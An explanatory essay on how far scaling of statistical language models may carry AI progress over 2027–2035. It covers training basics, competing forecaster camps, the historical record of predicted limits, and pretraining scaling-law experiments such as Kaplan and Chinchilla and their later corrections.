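# How far simple statistical models and scaling can carry AI progress in the mid-term

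## What is being forecast, and what counts as a new foundation

The leading AI systems of 2026 are statistical models, meaning that their behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than from rules programmers wrote by hand. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build them with a procedure that can be described on one page, and have improved them largely by running it with more computing power ("compute") and more data. How much further this approach can carry AI over the mid-term, roughly 2027 to 2035, is an open question. It might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does almost all cognitive work at least as well as people, or someone may first have to find a different way for machines to represent the world or learn about it.

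Researchers were arguing about this before today's systems existed. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it comes from people using "scaling", "new idea" and "AGI" to mean different things.

### How developers train and run a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers start with a neural network, a web of simple arithmetic units with billions of adjustable numbers, the parameters, which begin at random values. They show it text, have it predict each next token, and compare the prediction with the token that really followed. The average error is the loss. For a text of N tokens,

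L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t),

so the model pays a penalty whenever it gave the right token a low probability. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69; one that gives it a hundredth has a loss of 4.6. An optimiser then works out which way a small change in each parameter would lower the loss, and nudges them all in that direction. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. The whole stage is pretraining, and the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training is the training compute. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's performance to its size, data or compute.

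Pretraining produces a model that continues text plausibly, but much of the internet is bad text, so the continuations are often bad. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward. *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (updated October 2026), a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes two forms. In the older one, people rate the model's answers and developers make the preferred kind more likely. In the newer one, the model gets a problem with a checkable answer, such as a math puzzle, and writes out its reasoning. If the answer is right, developers adjust the parameters to make that sort of reasoning more likely. In its simplest version, this adjustment is much like the one in pretraining, except that the model wrote the text itself and the reward determines the size of the adjustment.

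After training, the developers freeze the model's parameters. The model writes a token, adds it to the text, and reads the whole text again before writing the next one. "Reasoning at length" means writing many intermediate tokens before answering, which takes inference compute, the computing power used when a trained model works on a problem. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in software that gives it a memory and tools, so it can make a plan, run code, read the result and revise the plan.

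"Simple" here describes the recipe, meaning a general architecture, a training objective and an optimiser, which a programmer can write out in a few hundred lines. The fitted model is complex, with billions of parameters that no one can read off and explain, and that complexity comes from the data it is trained on. The recipe has also become more complicated. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes elaborate later stages of training, full of artificial tasks and hand-picked data, which over the past year have begun to match or overtake pretraining in compute.

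### Three sizes of new idea

The smallest kind of new idea is a new way to use compute within the recipe, such as RL on checkable problems. The network is still a transformer and an optimiser still adjusts its parameters, but the training signal comes from a different source. 80,000 Hours calls these ideas "drivers" of progress and estimates that a new one has appeared every one or two years.

The transformer is the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most language models still use. It lets the model draw directly on any earlier token in the text, whereas the usual earlier designs compressed the preceding text into a running summary, and it suits chips that do many calculations at once. 80,000 Hours estimates that fundamental advances such as the transformer and deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) come about once every ten years. At that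 rate, roughly one should arrive between 2027 and 2035. But the estimate rests on very few cases. The image-recognition result that set off the deep learning boom came in 2012, only five years before the transformer, and no advance generally agreed to be as large has appeared in the nine years since the transformer.

The largest change would be to abandon learned neural prediction altogether, for instance in favor of a machine that reasons with explicit symbols and rules, or one that engineers derive from a worked-out theory of intelligence. No such system competes with the leading models today.

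"New foundations" means changes in how systems represent information or learn that more compute, more data and ordinary refinement of the present recipe would not produce. RL for reasoning does not meet that definition, but a departure from neural prediction clearly does. An advance as large as the transformer can be either a refinement or a new foundation, and a useful test is whether more compute could have achieved the same result. For example, a new architecture that reaches today's performance with a tenth of the compute is a refinement, because the present recipe gets there with ten times as much. A new architecture that learns lastingly from a handful of experiences on the job would be a new foundation if no amount of compute could give the present recipe that ability.

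The test is hard to apply because nobody knows in advance what a larger budget will achieve. One example is continual learning, meaning lasting learning from experience after deployment without a separate retraining run. Genewein and colleagues distinguish "evolutions" of the current paradigm from "paradigm shifts" such as completely new architectures or optimisation procedures. They count continual learning as an evolution, partly because a large community is already working on it with frontier-scale models. By contrast, the 80,000 Hours case for slower progress includes the argument that AI will not learn most jobs without continual learning and far greater learning efficiency, and that these will take a bigger breakthrough.

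### One system, two verdicts

A coding agent of 2026 is a transformer that its developers pretrained on text, rewarded for solving problems with checkable answers, allowed to reason at length, and equipped with tools for running code and looking things up. People on opposite sides of the debate can accept this description and still disagree about whether scaling succeeded.

The line of work behind such agents took off with o1, a model that OpenAI made in 2024 by applying RL to an existing model, GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer and outsiders mostly cannot, GPT-4 had done slightly better than guessing in 2023. According to 80,000 Hours, o1 scored 70 per cent, about level with the experts. (The comparison flatters RL somewhat, since GPT-4o was itself a newer model than GPT-4.)

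Someone who believes in scaling would see this as a clear success. The developers gave a general learner a reward and a lot of compute, and it found its own tactics without anyone writing down how to do chemistry. The result fits the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" from 2019, that general methods which exploit computation beat hand-built knowledge in the long run.

A sceptic can answer that "scaling" used to mean larger pretraining runs. In 2024 many people thought those were yielding less, and further progress came from an idea, a different training signal that had not seemed to work before 2023. The tools weaken the claim further, because a code interpreter is a conventional program that follows exact rules, and an agent that uses one for arithmetic has not learned to do arithmetic reliably itself.

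I think both descriptions are accurate, and that the quarrel is over what "scaling" has to hold fixed. 

The agent is evidence against scaling if scaling means only larger pretraining, but evidence for it if scaling means putting more compute into learned networks while researchers remain free to find better ways of using it. The second reading is the one worth forecasting because it describes what the companies do. But the more inventions we treat as refinements, the less any result could count against it. We therefore need to specify beforehand which inventions would count as new foundations.

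### From "prosaic AGI" to the present camps

In November 2016, some months before the transformer, Paul Christiano, a researcher on how to make AI do what people intend, introduced the term "prosaic AGI" for AI that would replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He thought developers would most likely train a superhuman version by reinforcement learning. He put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10 per cent, because he knew of no convincing argument against it and because for thirty years learning algorithms with plenty of computation had done surprisingly well against approaches that required understanding "how to think". If prosaic AGI was possible at all, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within ten to twenty years, which means by some date between 2026 and 2036. He expected that developers would still have large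 architectural decisions to make, so an advance as large as the transformer could also count as prosaic.

The older view was that a theory of intelligence had to come first. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, defended a version of it in the same years. They pointed to the expert systems of the 1970s, which relied on improvised rules until Judea Pearl and others worked out the mathematics of probabilistic graphical models, a way to represent which facts bear on which. They suspected that the field still lacked several equally important tools, such as an account of how a machine could build descriptions of the world at many levels at once. Critics replied that graphical models had replaced hand-written rules in only a few fields, while neural networks were replacing them nearly everywhere, and that training generated the complexity engineers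 used to write.

Much of the institute's argument concerned safety. The institute argued that people who build a mind they do not understand cannot be confident about what it will do, which can be true even if they succeed in building it. For a forecast, the relevant claim is the stronger one that they would fail to build it without a theory. A decade of increasingly capable models built without such a theory has made this claim harder to defend but has not refuted it, since those models are not yet AGI on most definitions.

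*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND, sorts current opinion into three archetypes and divides one of them in two. The report synthesises published views and contains no new data. Language models drafted most of it, and the human authors then checked and revised the text.

| Position in Sarma and colleagues | View of present methods | Implied date |
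|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | The current architecture suffices, with incremental improvements | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift advocate, nearer end | Scaling continues to help, but AGI needs targeted architectural innovations | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm shift advocate, sceptical end | Deep learning hits fundamental limits and AGI needs a new paradigm | 2050s or later |
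| Economic sceptic | Technical progress may be fast, but barriers to deployment slow its effects | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

The economic sceptics address how fast society will adopt the technology. The other rows concern whether the scaling trend will continue and whether it leads to general intelligence, which Sarma and colleagues together call the capability crux. One can expect the trend to continue without believing that it leads to general intelligence.

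Their middle archetype is too broad to use here. They write that its members agree that the road to AGI runs through deep learning, but in the table they place people who think deep learning hits fundamental limits at its sceptical end. Separating three positions is clearer.

The first view is that scaling with ordinary refinements is enough. Sarma and colleagues give Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as its example. Proponents argue that scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude, that there is no principled reason to expect them to fail at any particular size, and that tools, retrieval and long reasoning can supply what raw prediction lacks.

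The second is that deep learning is sound but needs one or more large advances. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, took this view in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to The Decoder, he called 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling", said the field was returning to an "age of research", and wanted models that learn more efficiently, as people do. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, thinks language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, but he also belongs in this group because the alternative he has designed is still a neural network that learns by prediction.

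The third view is that the approach is fundamentally wrong. Its defenders argue that fluent text is not evidence of understanding, and that systems that match patterns in their training data will remain brittle in cases those patterns don't cover. Emily Bender and her co-authors coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" for such systems in 2021. The scientist and critic Gary Marcus is close to this view and has deep doubts about how far deep learning can go.

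Genewein and colleagues write of a "relatively broad consensus" that the current paradigm as it stands will not reach human-level AGI, though they cite no survey for it. Someone who holds the first position and expects ordinary refinements can still agree with this claim, because they class most of the missing ingredients they name, such as working memory and near-unlimited context, as evolutions.

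The first two positions could both be right. If scaled-up systems become good enough at AI research, they might find the missing advance themselves. AGI would then need a new foundation, but scaling would have produced it. Sarma and colleagues describe a more pessimistic view, that present architectures may be unable even to invent the ones that would work, so people would have to invent them.

### Which AGI, and by when

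Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI in use. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A stricter definition requires systems to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Transformative AI" is defined by a change in society as large as the Industrial Revolution rather than by abilities. Genewein and colleagues use a lower threshold, the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. A forecaster with one fixed view of technical progress could give a different year for each definition.

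The wording of a question can greatly change the date that people forecast. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median forecast for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues partly attribute this 69-year gap to deployment, which they take full automation to require, but they also list it among the effects of framing. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a very eventful year in AI, the first median moved by 13 years, less than a fifth of the gap.

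Whether AGI requires new foundations also depends partly on how it is defined. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed scoring AI on ten domains of human cognition taken from psychological testing. They gave GPT-5 57 per cent and found critical deficits, including in long-term memory. By that standard, a system that cannot form lasting memories is not AGI, however much work it does, so continual learning is close to a requirement. Under the charter's definition, a company could try to compensate for the missing memory with notes, retrieval and very long contexts, and the system would qualify if it did the work.

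The question for 2027 to 2035 is whether a system with the ability will exist. Sarma and colleagues separate this from whether the system is deployed and how it affects society. In their example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct.

The period matters because 80,000 Hours expects growth in compute and the research workforce to slow at some point around 2028 to 2032. If so, the period includes a few more years of fast growth followed by several slower ones. A failure to reach AGI by 2035 would then be hard to interpret, because the recipe might have reached its own limit or there might simply not have been enough compute.

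## The historical record of simple methods and of predicted limits

Nobody can check a forecast for 2035 yet, but people have made similar forecasts for decades, and many of the older ones can now be checked. Some were about methods, such as the prediction that a crude program with a lot of data would beat a clever one with little. Others were about limits, where someone predicted that a certain kind of program would never manage a particular task.

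### A billion words

In 2001, most researchers in natural language processing trained their programs on a million words or fewer and competed to find better learning algorithms for that amount of text. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, tried existing algorithms on a thousand times as much text.

The two Microsoft researchers tested how well programs could choose between words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than". The program sees a sentence with the word missing and has to pick the right one. Any well-edited text already contains the answers, so they could collect a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature without labeling it by hand. They trained four simple learners on larger and larger portions of this text, then tested them on a million words of the Wall Street Journal,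 which they had kept out of the training text. Averaged over ten sets of confusable words, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the text grew tenfold, and it was still rising at a billion words.

They reported exact figures for two of the sets:

| Training text | "then" or "than" | "among" or "between" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words with correct answers | 96.2% | 81.8% |
| The same, plus text from a pool of 100 million words that the programs labelled themselves | 97.2% | 82.7% |
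| The same, with a pool of 500 million words | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| 1 billion words with correct answers | 98.8% | 90.2% |

When the extra text was labelled with correct answers, training on it removed two thirds of the errors on "then" and "than" and almost half of those on "among" and "between". The middle rows come from a cheaper method, in which ten copies of a learner labelled new text and Banko and Brill kept only the cases where all ten agreed. This reduced errors slightly at first, then brought no further improvement.

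In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, the same researchers found that their worst learner trained on about 20 million words beat their best trained on one million. The choice of algorithm still mattered. The simplest learner, which stores only the words on either side of the gap, was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion.

They also drew the learning curve only up to one million words, where it seemed to be levelling off. Anyone who saw only that graph would have concluded that more text was nearly useless. The apparent plateau came partly from the graph's linear axis, which makes gains that come with each tenfold increase in text look as if they are tapering off.

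Finally, Banko and Brill sorted by hand a sample of the errors that one learner still made after training on a billion words. In 57 per cent of them, the helpful nearby word had never appeared in training, so more text might fix them. In 42 per cent, the nearby words were not enough to determine the right answer, and Banko and Brill concluded that more text would not help a program that looked only at those words.

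### From counts to predictions

The same idea works for predicting any next word. An n-gram is a run of n words, and an n-gram model counts the runs in its training text and divides:

P(next word | context) = count(context followed by next word) / count(context).

Suppose the training text is three sentences: "the cat sat on the mat", "the cat sat on the rug" and "the dog lay on the rug". A trigram model (n = 3) predicts each word from the two before it. "On the" occurs three times, twice before "rug" and once before "mat", so the model gives "rug" a probability of 2/3 and "mat" 1/3.

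After "the dog", the model gives "sat" a probability of 0/1, or zero, because "the dog" occurs only once, before "lay". It therefore gives zero probability to "the dog sat on the rug", which any reader of the three sentences would accept. The usual repair is backoff, which shortens the context by a word whenever the count is zero. "Dog sat" has not occurred either, so the model uses how common each single word is. "Sat" makes up 2 of the 18 words, so it gets 1/9, before a discount that keeps the probabilities adding up to one. But "cat" also gets 1/9, and "the" gets 1/3, which makes "the dog the" three times as likely as "the dog sat".

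Larger models still have this weakness, but it is harder to see. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) quotes a sentence generated by a trigram model of Jane Austen's prose, in which a man speaks "with a smile of associating and now and then I bowed". Each run of three words is plausible, but the sentence as a whole makes no sense.

More text does reduce the problem of unseen runs of words. Brants, Popat and colleagues at Google (*Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, 2007) trained n-gram models on up to 2 trillion tokens and stored up to 300 billion n-grams. A translation system uses such a model to rank candidate wordings by how natural they sound. They compared Kneser-Ney smoothing, the standard way to handle unseen runs, which carefully adjusts the counts, with a much cruder method they called Stupid Backoff. When a run is unseen, Stupid Backoff multiplies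 the frequency of a shorter run by a fixed penalty, without making the results add up to one. As the amount of text grew, Stupid Backoff came close to Kneser-Ney smoothing in translation quality.

But the number of possible sequences grows much faster than any library. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10^25 sequences of five words. Even if only one in a billion makes sense, 10^16 remain, about 5,000 times the number of tokens in Google's largest training text.

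Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, measured how long a stretch of ordinary writing can get before it no longer appears in the training data. Their program has no cap on n. It finds the longest stretch of immediately preceding text that occurs anywhere in the training data and counts what came next. They used 360 billion tokens and filtered out documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. The program gave the correct next token a probability above one half in 47 per cent of cases, against 29 per cent for a five-gram model. With a match of fifteen tokens or more it was right over three quarters of the time, but the median match was only six tokens long, so a typical seven-token stretch of a new document did not appear anywhere in the 360 billion tokens.

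### What neural networks added

Four years before Google's trillion-token models, *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) identified two faults in n-gram models, which rely on counts of word sequences. The models of the day looked back only one or two words, and they could not represent similarities between words. Someone who has read "the cat is walking in the bedroom" should find "a dog was running in a room" less surprising, but the two sentences share almost nothing that an n-gram model can use.

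Their remedy was to give each word a list of adjustable numbers, set during training along with the rest of a neural network. The network computes its predictions from these numbers, so words with similar numbers lead to similar predictions. Training gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar surroundings, because that reduces the loss. With enough text, "dog" and "cat" get similar numbers, and each occurrence of "the cat sat" then makes "the dog sat" more probable. A single training sentence therefore changes the network's predictions for an enormous number of sentences that nobody has written. Later designs, including the transformer, dealt with the short context.

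These learned representations were a new foundation relative to n-grams by the test of whether more compute could have produced the same result, since no feasible amount of text would have given a counting program the ability. Yet the replacement was also a simple statistical model that learned from raw text by predicting the next word. A critic who said in 2007 that n-gram models would reach a limit would have been right, but would have been badly wrong to conclude that predicting text was a dead end.

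### Two essays about scale

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Halevy, Norvig and Pereira argued from experience with n-gram models that language is too irregular for elegant theories, and that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. They attributed the success of speech recognition and translation to the huge number of transcripts and translations that people already produce for other purposes, which can serve as training examples. They also cited a program that fills holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs, which did poorly with thousands of images to draw on and well with millions. Encoding knowledge by hand looked impractical by comparison, as one project had spent $10,000 per page to formalise a chemistry textbook.

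"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" gave practical advice, half of which has aged very well. It told researchers to learn from unlabelled data because there is so much more of it, as pretraining now does. The paper also advised trusting the words themselves over abstract representations, arguing that these are hard to learn and likely to lose information, and it favoured storing the data over summarising it in a fixed set of parameters. That half has not aged well, since today's language models summarise text in parameters and turn every word into abstract numbers.

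In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues for the importance of compute rather than data, using examples from four fields. In chess, massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Search and self-play succeeded in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that used knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in vision, learned networks displaced hand-designed edge detectors. Sutton argues that researchers work as if their computing power were fixed, although it grows enormously over slightly more time than a typical project takes. In his account, building in human knowledge is satisfying and helps at first, but the gains later plateau and the built-in knowledge makes the method harder to scale.

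One objection to Sutton's argument is survivorship bias. If we look at each field after the fact and pick out the general method that won, general methods will always seem to win. Sutton treats speech recognition's move from older statistical models to deep learning as a further step in the same direction, but anyone who had bet on scaling the older models was wrong. He doesn't count the general methods that stalled despite plenty of compute, which would include n-gram models. Neural networks would once have been included too. 80,000 Hours traces the deep learning boom to ideas from the 1970s and 1980s that needed more data and computing power than was available at the time.

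Another objection is that the winning methods contain a good deal of human design. Sutton grants that vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. This builds in the human knowledge that a cat in the left corner looks like a cat in the right corner, although Sutton says we should not build in simple ideas about space. Engineers also chose how information should flow in the transformer when they designed attention, its mechanism for drawing on earlier tokens. Search needs someone to supply the rules of the game, and Sutton notes that learning played little part in the 1997 chess program, so its method of evaluating positions had to come largely from its makers.

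He can fairly reply that these assumptions are few and general, and that some of them turn out to be temporary. In 2020 Google researchers showed that a transformer with no convolution could match the best convolutional networks at recognising images, provided it had enough images to train on. So his history is evidence against using built-in knowledge as a substitute for computation, but much weaker evidence against designs that let a system use more computation. Before the experiments are done, people often disagree about which of these a design does.

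The economist Brad DeLong raises a different difficulty in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025), which republishes Sutton's essay with comments. He accepts that compute and general methods keep winning, but asks which problems resemble search and learning closely enough for this to continue. Sutton's four examples do not settle that question, because they all come from fields with clear measures of success, and two are board games.

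### Limits that people predicted

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed, because he believed no text in the world explained this. According to 80,000 Hours, GPT-3.5 could answer a question about this with some consistency within months, and GPT-4 answered it easily. LeCun may well have meant the physical intuition a robot needs, which a correct sentence does not demonstrate. But his stated reason, that the information was missing from text, was mistaken. Facts that nobody spells out can still leave traces in how people write about tables, trays and spilled coffee.

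Winograd schemas, which Hector Levesque proposed in 2011, are pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Many researchers thought that only a system with common sense could reliably work out what the pronoun refers to. The first system to beat chance scored 57.1 per cent in 2018, and a language model with extra training on such problems scored 90.1 per cent a year later, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023).

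In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis, the deep learning critic Marcus and colleagues accepted that machines had beaten the test. Either the systems had acquired common sense, or the test could be passed without it, as *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* concludes. The critics have reasonably fallen back on the second explanation, but if passing the test never showed understanding, then earlier systems' failures were weak evidence that they lacked it.

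Marcus published his most famous prediction, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", in Nautilus in 2022. As a forecast that progress would stall, it failed. GPT-4 appeared the next year, and reasoning models followed. 80,000 Hours reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems designed to remain too hard for AI.

Marcus now makes a narrower claim. In an October 2025 lecture at the Royal Society, which R&D World covered in 2026, he said that scaling laws are empirical observations and can stop holding, as Moore's law did. He had predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint, and thought it was "just okay" when it arrived. He also said that AI systems still do badly outside their training data, citing examples such as image generators that draw five hands when asked for three.

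He is right that nobody has derived scaling laws from first principles in a way that guarantees they will continue. Individual blunders are weaker evidence because developers tend to fix them. His general complaint that the technology is uneven has held up better, and even OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls it "very jagged".

Marcus also claims converts. Sutton has publicly praised him for his criticism of language models. R&D World calls this a reversal, though it is a smaller one than it sounds, because *The Bitter Lesson* recommends search and learning in general and does not mention language models. In 2026 Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* cited a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, who had said he would bet that there is another architecture to find that would be as large a gain as the transformer was over its predecessors. Fourteen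 months earlier Altman had claimed to know how to build AGI, which is in some tension with that remark. But Marcus's headline goes further than the remark, in which Altman said that a better architecture probably exists, not that AGI needs one.

Talk of a slowdown in late 2024 was partly right. That December, the Wall Street Journal ran a story about GPT-5's troubles on the day OpenAI announced results for o3, its second reasoning model. OpenAI claimed that o3 solved 25 per cent of FrontierMath, where o1 had solved almost nothing. The inference that AI progress was ending proved wrong within weeks, but the narrower claim that pretraining runs were growing more slowly had merit. 80,000 Hours accepts that claim, but says growth slowed because developers had found something more effective to spend on, and that larger pretraining runs are still worthwhile.

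Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away and that agents would take that long to become dependable colleagues. He has also said that the best models solve hard mathematics but fail at "some very dumb problems". OpenAI's Greg Brockman has since said that new releases went from handling about 20 per cent of a user's tasks to about 80 per cent. Brockman has a commercial interest in that claim, but if it is even roughly true, agents have improved faster than Karpathy's remarks suggested. Karpathy did not name any task that AI would never be able to do, and his decade runs to 2035, so it is too early to judge his forecast.

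Optimists have also predicted poorly, mostly by getting dates wrong. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train them.

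### What a list of fallen limits is worth

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success, after s successes in n similar trials, as (s + 1)/(n + 2). Four predicted limits discussed above did not hold: LeCun's table, the Winograd schemas, Marcus's wall and the end of progress in 2024. If these count as similar trials, the chance that the next predicted limit will also fail to hold is 5/6, or 83 per cent.

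The estimate is unreliable because it depends on who chooses the examples. People remember a confident "never" that failed within a year more readily than a dull prediction that held. If we add the two limits that Bengio and colleagues and Banko and Brill identified, which held for the methods they described, the estimate drops to 5/8. The rule also assumes that the trials are alike, but the weaknesses that remain in 2026 have survived years of rapid scaling, so they are probably harder to overcome on average than the earlier ones were.

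The record justifies distrust of anyone who declares a task forever beyond systems that learn from data. It gives more support to claims that identify the mechanism behind a limit. Bengio and colleagues explained why counting words could not generalise, and more text did not solve the problem. Some current criticisms also identify a mechanism, such as the claim that a model with frozen parameters cannot retain what it learns from its work. Such a claim can be correct about the mechanism and still be a bad guide to how long the limit will last, since the remedy may already be published. The neural language model dates from 2003, and six years later three leading researchers at Google were still advising their colleagues to count words.

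## Scaling experiments on pretraining

Compute, data and ideas all grew together, so nobody can tell from the historical record what more compute alone would have achieved. Researchers come closer to an answer with scaling experiments, in which they train dozens or hundreds of models with one recipe and vary only the size of the model and the amount of text. They fit a curve to the models' final losses, extend it to predict the loss of a larger model, and then train that model to check the prediction.

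### Two laws and a test

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI measured how the loss of transformer language models changes with scale. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and were trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law, which means that multiplying an input such as compute by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. When compute was allocated optimally, the exponent was about 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplied the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

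Kaplan and colleagues found that, at a fixed number of parameters, changing a network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss. This is some of the best evidence that a simple recipe is enough to lower the loss, although they mostly compared transformers with other transformers.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" wrongly recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers roughly followed this advice and soon had models with hundreds of billions of parameters, each trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

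Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. They traced their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, which developers reduce as training proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, which made training on less text look worse than it was. Most of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained were also much smaller.

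One of the three methods Hoffmann and colleagues used was to fit this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because even a perfect model cannot predict with certainty which of several reasonable words a writer chose. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third is for finite training data. A and B set the size of these penalties, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Together the two penalties make up the reducible loss. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the compute is C ≈ 6ND.

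Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their conclusion with a larger run. DeepMind already had Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and they estimated from their curves that the same compute would be better used to train a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters on far more text. They trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 per cent against Gopher's 60.0. They also switched to a better optimiser, which may explain some of the gain, and they had only these two runs at large scale.

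### What it costs to halve the reducible loss

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were also wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered most of the data from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and found that the formula fitted them poorly. The reported confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The constants also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla had used 20. The fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original researchers confirmed, and rounding added to the error.

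| | Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | The same, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 91 times | 88 times | 49 times |

The last row follows from the others. For a compute budget C, loss is lowest when N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Both penalties then shrink as C^−γ, where γ = αβ/(α+β). With the corrected constants, γ = 0.3478 × 0.3658 / 0.7136 = 0.178, so halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/γ), or about 49, times the compute.

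For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives a loss of about 1.97, made up of 1.817 that is irreducible, 0.081 from limited model size and 0.075 from limited data. Halving the reducible part would require 49 times the compute, enough to train a model of about 510 billion parameters on 9.3 trillion tokens. Total loss would fall by only 4 per cent, to about 1.90. The geometric mean of the probability the model gives the right token would rise from 13.9 to 15.0 per cent, and a perfect predictor would reach only 16.2 per cent. Halving the reducible part again would require another factor of 49, or about 2,400 times Chinchilla's compute in all.

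Average loss is a poor guide to a model's value, so these returns may not be as terrible as they look. Most tokens in ordinary text are either easy to predict or inherently unpredictable. Tokens that require hard reasoning, such as the result of a long calculation, are so rare that a model could get much better at predicting them with little change in its average loss.

It is also unclear how much reducible loss remains. The original and corrected values of E, the irreducible loss, differ by 0.12, while the corrected formula puts Chinchilla's entire reducible loss at 0.16. Claims that language models are close to this limit or far from it therefore depend heavily on E, which is hard to measure.

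### How well the curves extrapolate

Forecasts will be too optimistic if they leave out the floor, the level below which scaling cannot reduce the loss. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tests this on Pythia, a public family of models, by fitting curves to the five smallest models and extrapolating to larger ones. At 12 billion parameters, the curve without a floor predicted a loss that was 0.50 too low. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, adding the floor reduced the average error in the predicted loss from 22 per cent to 6 per cent.

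Even with the right formula, the data may not determine the constants. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four sets of training runs from the literature and looked for all the curves that fitted each set at least as well as the curve from the standard procedure. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the most optimistic and most pessimistic estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Some of this spread came from poor fitting, which better software can fix. But in an artificial example where both curves were provably within 1 per cent of the best possible fit, their estimates still differed by a factor of 75.

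Real extrapolations have sometimes been much more accurate than this range suggests. The open Delphi suite contains 81 small runs with a shared recipe and seven larger ones, the largest using 333 times the compute of the biggest small run. According to *Meta Models* (2026), the standard Hoffmann-type curve, fitted to the small runs, predicted the larger runs' loss poorly, missing by 0.149 on average. The Delphi team's own earlier forecast missed by only 0.018, and a machine-learning method that corrects the standard curve's errors missed by 0.009.

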